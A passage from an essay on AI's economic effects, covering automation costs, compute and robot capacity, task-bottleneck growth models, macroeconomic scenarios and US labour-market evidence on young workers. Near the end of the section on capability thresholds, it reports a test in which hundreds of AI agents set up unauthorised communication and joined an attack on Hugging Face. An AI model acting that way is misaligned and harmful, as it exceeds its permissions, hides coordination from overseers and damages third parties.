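Here $s$ is the share of the worker's time on the visual part of the task that the AI saves. $U_0$ is the uncertainty at the start, $U_{AI}$ is the uncertainty left after using the AI, and $U_{req}$ is the most that is acceptable for the job. The uncertainty among $n$ equally likely answers is $\ln n$. If a biologist has to identify one of 500 species with certainty, and the AI narrows them down to five, it saves $\ln 100/\ln 500$, or 74%, of the biologist's time on the visual part.

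The researchers then estimated the costs and benefits for real jobs. They adapted an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, varying the training data, the model's size and the number of categories, to find out what each level of accuracy would require. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes, and used GPT-4o to estimate how many visual decisions each task involves. They used wage and employment statistics to value the time saved.

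If every firm has to build its own system, only 10.8% of this visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. Most firms are too small to recover the cost of the engineers and data. If one system can serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, the total rises to 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 points.

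The study concludes that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, but its results support this mainly where firms cannot share systems. Sharing within an industry already makes automation worthwhile for 96.7% of the pay, and the partly automated systems at that scale do 93.4% of the visual work on average. Difficult tasks are an exception. Sharing within an industry would let AI take over about 24% of airport screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, but only about 6% of zoologists' time, all of it through partial automation.

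Language models are closer to the shared case, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model to everyone. But each firm still has to connect the model to its own files and find out where it makes mistakes, and it cannot always share the cost of that work with other firms. The formula for time saved also tends to overstate how much time partial automation saves. It is based on experiments, mostly with quick decisions, in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. The biologist may take longer to tell the last five species apart than to rule out the other 495.

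The study finds that even if one system served the whole economy, computer vision could profitably automate only work that accounts for less than 4% of total US pay, because looking at things is a small part of most jobs.

### The falling price of AI

The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or software engineering fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a faster rate, about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five tests that include games of skill.

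Part of this decline comes from competition and may not last, because a company cannot keep cutting its profit margin once its price is near cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone made AI about three times cheaper each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the 90% confidence interval for one version of that estimate at 1.5 to 6.8 times, and the contribution from better hardware at about another 1.3 times. The rest of the decline seems to reflect smaller margins. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

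The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running them on the same tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and produce more text before answering. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get o3's best result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. This is compatible with falling prices, since a new ability can be expensive when it first appears and much cheaper a year later.

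Waiting for AI's cost to fall therefore adds a delay to a capability forecast. The next table shows how many months AI would take to match a person's cost, depending on its initial cost. The threefold rate is roughly how fast costs would fall if only algorithms kept improving.

| AI's cost when it first can do the task | Price falls 3x a year | Price falls 5x a year | Price falls 13x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
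| Twice the person's cost | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times the person's cost | 25 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times the person's cost | 50 months | 34 months | 22 months |

People disagree about whether AI starts out more expensive than human workers. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord took a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task, and divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord argues that if hourly costs keep rising with task length, practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

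The highest of these figures are the least reliable. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from an older model, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. Dividing by the horizon may also exaggerate the cost, because a model's measured horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, and the budget has to cover those too. Even if o3 did cost $350 an hour, a fivefold annual fall in prices would bring that down to the engineer's $120 in eight months. For cognitive work, running costs alone look more likely to delay automation by months or a couple of years than by decades. The cost of having people check the work could delay it for longer, since it depends on wages and does not fall with the price of computing.

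### How many AI workers the chips could run

Even if AI were cheaper than people, it could not do most work without enough chips to run it. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the most advanced models at once, or billions running efficient open models.

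Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so 33 to 171 million of them could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The US labour force has about 170 million people. But an hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task. At Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, the same chips could support 23 to 120 million full-time employees, if nobody used the chips for training, research or anything else.

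According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, it would increase about twentyfold in two years.

The leading AI companies may still run short of compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute could grow faster than chip production if they took a larger share. Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years. It also doubts that chip production could speed up much without dramatic economic changes, since annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion. Investment could even fall. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of data-centre bonds vulnerable if the price of AI output falls.

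If compute becomes scarce, employers will use it first where it saves them the most. They will pay more for an hour of agent time that replaces $100 of legal work than for one that replaces $10 of data entry. AI could then take over some of the best-paid cognitive work before much of the worst-paid, even if it is equally good at both.

### Physical work

A company can copy a new AI model onto every suitable chip it has within hours, but it has to build each robot. Robots can already do many physical tasks, but rarely as cheaply as people.

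A machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person, as an invented example shows. A robot costs $60,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years, so its purchase price comes to $5 an hour. Maintenance, electricity and computing add $3, and a supervisor paid $30 an hour to oversee five robots adds $6, for a total of $14 an hour. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it takes two hours and costs $28 to do what a worker who costs $25 an hour does in one.

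Better AI could lower the cost without any change to the robot's body. If it let one person supervise 20 robots, the cost would fall from $28 to $19. But in a small restaurant that needed the robot for only 1,000 hours a year, the cost would be $58, because the purchase price would be spread over fewer hours. Robots therefore tend to save money first in warehouses and factories, where the same work continues all day. Errors can also cost more than in office work, because physical damage, such as a broken window, has to be repaired.

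Automating office work could also make robots more cost-competitive by raising wages for physical work. If those wages rose by 34%, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the $25 worker would cost $33.50, more than the original $28 robot.

Factories would then have to make enough robots. In the example, each robot does about as much work in a year as one full-time person. If factories made 100,000 of them in the first year and increased production by 30% a year, it would take about 19 years to make 50 million. If production doubled every year, it would take nine years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If robot production grew at that rate, it would take about seven years. That rate is probably optimistic for robots, because much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips, and a better robot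 still needs its own motors and joints. Robots could speed this up once they were good enough to help build robot factories.

A forecast for cognitive work is therefore not a forecast for most labour. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model, and largely for that reason do not extend it beyond 2030. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do entirely from home make up 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages, so if AI took over all of those jobs and no others, it would do less than half of US work by either measure. AI would also do some of the cognitive tasks in other jobs, such as writing a nurse's notes or a builder's invoices, which could bring its share of wages above half, but most people with jobs would still have them.

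## How unautomated tasks and slow adoption hold back the rest

Most economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected cheap and very capable AI but still forecast modest growth. The main argument for expecting both is that the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from the tasks it can. Organisations may also need years to hand over work that AI can already do.

### When half of all tasks become free

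Economists usually write the argument about remaining tasks as a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y=\left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $y_i$ is how much of task $i$ the economy completes, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below one, a shortage of one task limits total output, however much of the others gets done. For example, a restaurant that can cook unlimited meals still cannot serve more than its staff can carry to the tables.

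With $\sigma$ at 0.5, output is one divided by the average of $1/y_i$. Suppose people do every task at first and each $y_i$ is 1, so output is 1. Machines then take over half of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, so $1/y_i$ falls to zero for those tasks. The displaced workers move to the other half, which doubles the number of people there and cuts $1/y_i$ to 1/2. The average over all tasks is now 1/4, so output is 4. Improving the machines at the tasks they already do cannot raise output further, because those tasks already add nothing to the average.

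In a model where total output is the harmonic mean of the output of each task, the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. If machines make 90% of tasks free and the displaced workers move to the remaining tenth, those tasks have ten times as many workers, and total output rises a hundredfold before it stops growing. If the workers could not move, output would rise only tenfold, or twofold if machines made half of tasks free.

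More generally, when machines make a share $\beta$ of tasks free and all the workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The result is very sensitive to $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output 2.7-fold, and automating 90% raises it 27-fold. At 0.75, the increases are 16-fold and 10,000-fold. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

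### The difference between nearly all and all

In this limiting case, automated output is free and unlimited, so customers spend all their money on the tasks that people still do, and all income goes to the remaining workers.

Real machines cost money and are in limited supply. The next table shows what happens when machines do a finite amount of each automated task, with $\sigma$ still at 0.5.

| Machine output on each automated task, compared with people's before | Output, half of tasks automated | Workers' share of income | Output, 90% of tasks automated | Workers' share of income |
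|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 83% | 10 | 10% |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 98% | 53 | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | Over 99% | 92 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

Automation can therefore greatly reduce workers' share of income before raising it. If 90% of tasks are automated and machines do ten times as much of them as people did, output is ten times higher, but workers earn the same total as before and the owners of the machines get the rest. As machine output grows further, the automated tasks become cheaper and spending moves to the human ones, which raises the workers' share.

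If machines can do everything, no human tasks are left for spending to shift to. When machine output is 1,000 times the old level, workers earn 92% of income if 90% of tasks are automated, 9% at 99%, and about 0.1% at 100%. With unlimited machine output, workers would earn all income at 99% and none at 100%. The change is this abrupt only in that limit, but a forecast that AI will do "almost all" tasks and a forecast that it will do "all" of them could still imply opposite outcomes for workers.

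### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back production, and they see evidence of them in the history of computing. Chips have about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of US private-business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Businesses bought far more computing, but its price fell even faster. If computing had been a good substitute for everything else, its share should have risen. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, points out that US growth also stayed at about 2% a year throughout.

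Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. In their model it has to be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, and most of the estimates they cite for that lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one. All of this evidence comes from a period when machines could do few cognitive tasks, so it may not hold for AI that can do many of them.

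Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with $\sigma$ at 0.3, making all the cognitive work in a third of the economy free and unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth. Their estimate assumes the displaced workers stay idle, so it is too low if they find other jobs. But it shows why an economist can take a forecast of superhuman office work seriously without expecting explosive economic growth.

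Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The world has not followed this faster path so far, since the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate.

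In the slower version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and falls towards 0.5% if they can't. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore not show whether full automation was coming.

The estimates behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the important tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates. On these figures, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

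Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts much earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, with growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises their model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that mainly improves AI.

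The objection about bottlenecks is stronger because it follows from the same arithmetic. Once 90% of tasks are free, customers spend all their money on the remaining 10%, and automating half of those would raise output from 100 to 400. The reward for removing a bottleneck grows as the others disappear, but it only helps where research can remove the bottleneck. It would do little for a task that the law requires people to do, and even a large reward might take a long time to produce a robot that can rewire an old house.

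Research has weak links too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones, another economist, and co-authors of how much research output could rise if AI did all the work that isn't physical. It could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run the experiments. AI research is closer to computer science, so it could speed up a great deal while medicine and manufacturing lag.

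Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, since damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run an economy.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on each other

Tasks within a single job depend on each other in the same way. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the value of a worker's output as the product of the quality of each task, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

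For example, a consultant might spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks, with the quality of each proportional to the time it gets. If a machine takes over one task, the consultant can spend 13.3 hours on each of the others, which multiplies the product of their qualities by 2.37. The firm's output can improve even if the machine does its task less than half as well as the consultant did.

The last task is much harder to automate. Once machines do the other three, the consultant spends all 40 hours on it and does it four times as well as at the start. A machine would have to do it even better, or save enough in wages to make up for the lower quality. In practice the required quality would be lower, because the fortieth hour on a task rarely improves the result as much as the tenth.

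Gans and Goldfarb conclude that comparing people and machines one task at a time is misleading, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Firms may therefore have to automate several tasks at once. If two machines cost $21 each and each raises the value of a $100 product by 20%, buying one loses $1, but buying both adds $44 of value for $42. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Measures that count the tasks in a job that AI can do would therefore overstate how many people AI will displace.

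Dependence between tasks can also speed up automation. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps, where AI can do several neighbouring steps without a person in between. A firm might then give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work to a person and back would outweigh the benefit of having that step done better. A small improvement in AI could join two short chains of AI steps into a long one, which would sharply raise productivity.

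### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's effects comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, he estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu adds up the savings on each task, weighted by how much the economy spends on it. In the notation of Korinek and colleagues, who use the same method as a first approximation, productivity rises by about

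$$s_L\times m\times d\times a$$

Here $s_L$ is the labour share, $m$ is the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, $d$ is how often people use AI for those tasks, and $a$ is the saving from each use, in logarithms.

Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work, and that AI would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He based the 14% estimate on early experiments with AI assistants, and his calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific progress.

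Most of the disagreement is about the inputs. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The same formula gives a productivity gain of about 14% for an AI system that could do half of all tasks, that people used 60% of the time and that cut costs by more than half. An estimate like Acemoglu's is reasonable for someone who expects AI to stay close to the chatbots of 2023, but not for someone who expects it to match human experts within a few years, because its inputs are for less capable AI.

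### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model that Korinek and colleagues published at the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 makes these inputs explicit. It covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. They estimate that in mid-2026, AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it about 10% of the time for those tasks, so it played a part in 1.4% of all work. Each of the model's scenarios assumes a different path from there.

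| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
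| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, the labour share 60% and unemployment 3.8%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and exclude advances in robotics.

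The share of work that involves AI has to grow 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, and threefold to reach the modest one. The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so mild economic effects in 2026 and 2027 would fit all of them.

The labour share rises to 100% in the limiting example but falls in every scenario, because AI in the scenarios is still far from free. Even in the extreme scenario, it cuts the cost of a task by only about 55%, so the owners of the machines still earn a lot from the work the machines take over. At this stage, automation moves income to capital faster than cheaper machines move it back to workers.

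Unemployment rises because displaced office workers need time to find other kinds of work, and the more disruptive scenarios assume this is harder than usual. The gain in output also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, output rises by 21% if capital is hard to expand and by 43% if it is available without limit at the usual return.

Very little of the 15% growth comes from faster research across the economy. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because physical tasks still slow research and new ideas take years to add up. Faster AI research matters much more. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model does not calculate that feedback; Korinek and colleagues include its gains in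 the productivity figures they assume. The paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, does calculate it, which is one reason its model can produce explosive growth and this one cannot.

Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could accelerate technology. Some also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all.

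Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of them by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Many people, then, already expect employers to let AI do less than it can.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on slow adoption. By "normal" the paper means that AI will spread as electricity did, though it also compares AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. After a technology is invented, companies have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work.

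In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that this view holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but says that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan still expects jobs to change radically and thinks people should learn the skills that AI makes more valuable.

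On this view, most workplaces would change slowly even after superhuman AI arrived, unless the AI could remove the obstacles to its use.

The telephone industry shows how long those obstacles can last. By the 1880s, inventors had built machines that could connect calls, but AT&T, then the largest US company, only began to replace its operators in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to nearly every other activity at AT&T having developed around the operators, so that the company could not replace them without changing much else.

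AI might shorten this process by doing some of the reorganising itself, whereas a mechanical switch could not redesign AT&T's billing system. Much of adoption is cognitive work, such as connecting old databases, documenting procedures and training staff, and software is what current AI does best. But AI cannot grant itself a licence or persuade a hospital's insurer to accept the risk. Korinek and colleagues note that people have taken up language models unusually quickly, but in late 2025 only 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% if larger firms are given more weight, and many of those used it for just a few tasks.

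New firms could avoid some of these obstacles. A start-up can organise its work around AI from the beginning, and its older competitors then have to adapt or lose customers. AT&T could wait because it dominated its market. This argument is most convincing for industries that are easy to enter, such as software and marketing. It is much weaker for hospitals, courts and schools, where customers often cannot switch and the government decides who may provide the service.

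### Two capability thresholds

How new firms might displace old ones depends on whether AI systems can work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm with $m$ workers, human or AI, produces this much per worker:

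$$\frac{F}{m}=L\times e^{1.75m/(1+m)}\times(1+m)^{c-1}$$

$L$ is the firm's competence. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of coordination, which keeps rising with size as long as the workers' average coordination, $c$, is below one. The most productive size for a firm is then

$$m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

The best firm size is 6 workers when $c$ is 0.75, about 43 when it is 0.96 and 174 when it is 0.99. When $c$ is above one, there is no best size, because a bigger firm is always more productive.

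Better competence raises output without changing the best team size. It also does not guarantee that AI will outperform people, because people can combine different strengths. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 alone, as does a writer with the opposite scores, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. When Imas and colleagues add AI with the competence and coordination of the average person working alone, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs, though the specialists' pay falls by 30%.

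The first threshold is AI that is better than every person at each task. Crossing it lowers costs and changes which human skills are scarce, but AI firms stay small. The second threshold is a coordination value above one. Once AI crosses it, a single giant AI firm takes over production in large markets, while people can keep working in markets too small to justify production on that scale.

Employment can fall gradually or all at once. In one simulation, a firm employs both people and AI, and it steadily cuts its human specialists to zero as AI's skills improve. In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI becomes better at coordinating. All 12 human specialists keep their jobs until $c$ reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all 12 lose their jobs at once. Jobs can therefore disappear suddenly once AI firms can undercut human firms, even if AI has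 not crossed the coordination threshold.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts and call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'". They argue it fits the present, when AI is very competent but has had little effect on employment. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, partly because the agents lost information when they passed work to one another. OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

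Their other example is a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages without permission, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not simply carry out their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents did work together on the attack. Poor teamwork on assigned tasks may therefore understate how well AI agents can coordinate, and a company that learned to direct them could expand much faster than today's tests suggest.

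## What labour markets show so far

Total US employment has changed little so far, which is consistent with employers being slow to hand work to AI. The clearest change is that employers now hire people in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this change AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of US firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of the work language models could affect, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

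Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 81% (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others, which gives the 19% gap in the study's headline. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it did not eliminate 19% of these jobs, because the gap also reflects growth in the other groups. For example, a young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap both by lowering employment in the exposed groups and by raising it in the others.

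Several details suggest that AI is contributing to the decline. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, although they face much the same business conditions. Employers have mostly cut hiring rather than laid people off, as one would expect if AI takes over the simple work that firms used to give beginners. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, whereas employment of young workers has held steady or grown where people mostly use it for help.

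Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for one difference at a time.

| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
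| All three | −8 points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, but they explain almost none of the difference. Education explains about half of it, though it is unclear why. Graduates may be losing out because AI is good at the textbook knowledge that a degree provides, in which case education is part of how AI affects them. Or the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have hurt them even without AI.

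Earlier over-hiring explains another part of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, the most exposed occupations grew 13 percentage points more than the least exposed ones. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and about 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom. But that reversal was complete by late 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

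A bigger problem is that the gap nearly disappears in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2 points could be due to chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% figure is a poor estimate for the country, though it is good evidence about those firms.

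### The same pattern with other explanations

Young workers' employment has also weakened in Denmark. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarises work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who compared firms that encourage their staff to use AI with firms that do not, and found no link between that encouragement and changes in employment. This counts against the simple explanation that AI is replacing beginners inside each firm, because the firms that encourage its use should then have cut back more. AI could still be responsible if firms stop hiring because they expect to automate later, or if they lose customers to rivals that use AI, but these explanations are harder to test.

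Hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has also weakened in the UK since 2022, according to research reported by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

In the US payroll records, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age, in jobs both more and less exposed to AI. A general slowdown like this could by itself produce an employment gap between young workers in the two kinds of job. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and the number of workers in their early twenties falls faster in those jobs during a hiring freeze. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

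Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work could account for the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. The results seem to differ because of the data, so neither study settles the question.

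Two recent studies of US graduates also appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the graduates most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. The result held when the study also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both findings could be right, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less than expected but is not unemployed.

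That may also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay. They measured average base salaries in exposed jobs, which leaves out people who fail to get those jobs.

### The whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for effects across all ages by tracking how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT came out, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the jobs most at risk should fall. On 14 October 2026 the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

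This does not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be about 1% of employment at those firms. A national survey could easily miss an effect that small, especially if some of the affected workers found other jobs.

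In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US reached a larger number by comparing white-collar employment with its past growth. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Only about 700,000 of the missing 1.5 million are jobs that existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 are jobs that the old trend would have added.

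The estimate is reliable only if the old trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes alongside AI. Job advertisements provide a more specific clue. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

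### Amodei's warning and his own economist's reading

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that Anthropic did not see a significant impact from AI on the US labour market. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) treats this as a rebuttal of Amodei's warning.

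McCrory's evidence was that unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation on the US government's list in which Claude handles every task, and people still have to direct it and catch its errors. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

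McCrory's forecast runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's warning to May 2030, so both could be right. For unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise by almost six percentage points in under four years, or about 10 million people in a labour force of 170 million. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with 11.9% unemployment in 2030, would exceed that level.

The July figures count against the stronger claim that AI already replaces office workers wholesale. They are less informative about people who have never had an office job. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* notes that research Anthropic published in March pointed to slower hiring of young people into some roles exposed to AI. Amodei's position has varied. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive, but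 in June he suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

### Why small effects fit two stories

One would expect small effects both from a technology that changes office work gradually and in the early years of a rapid change.

Suppose AI has put 0.2% of the workforce out of work. That share could grow by 0.1 percentage points a year, or it could double every year.

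| Years from now | Steady growth | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 3.2% |
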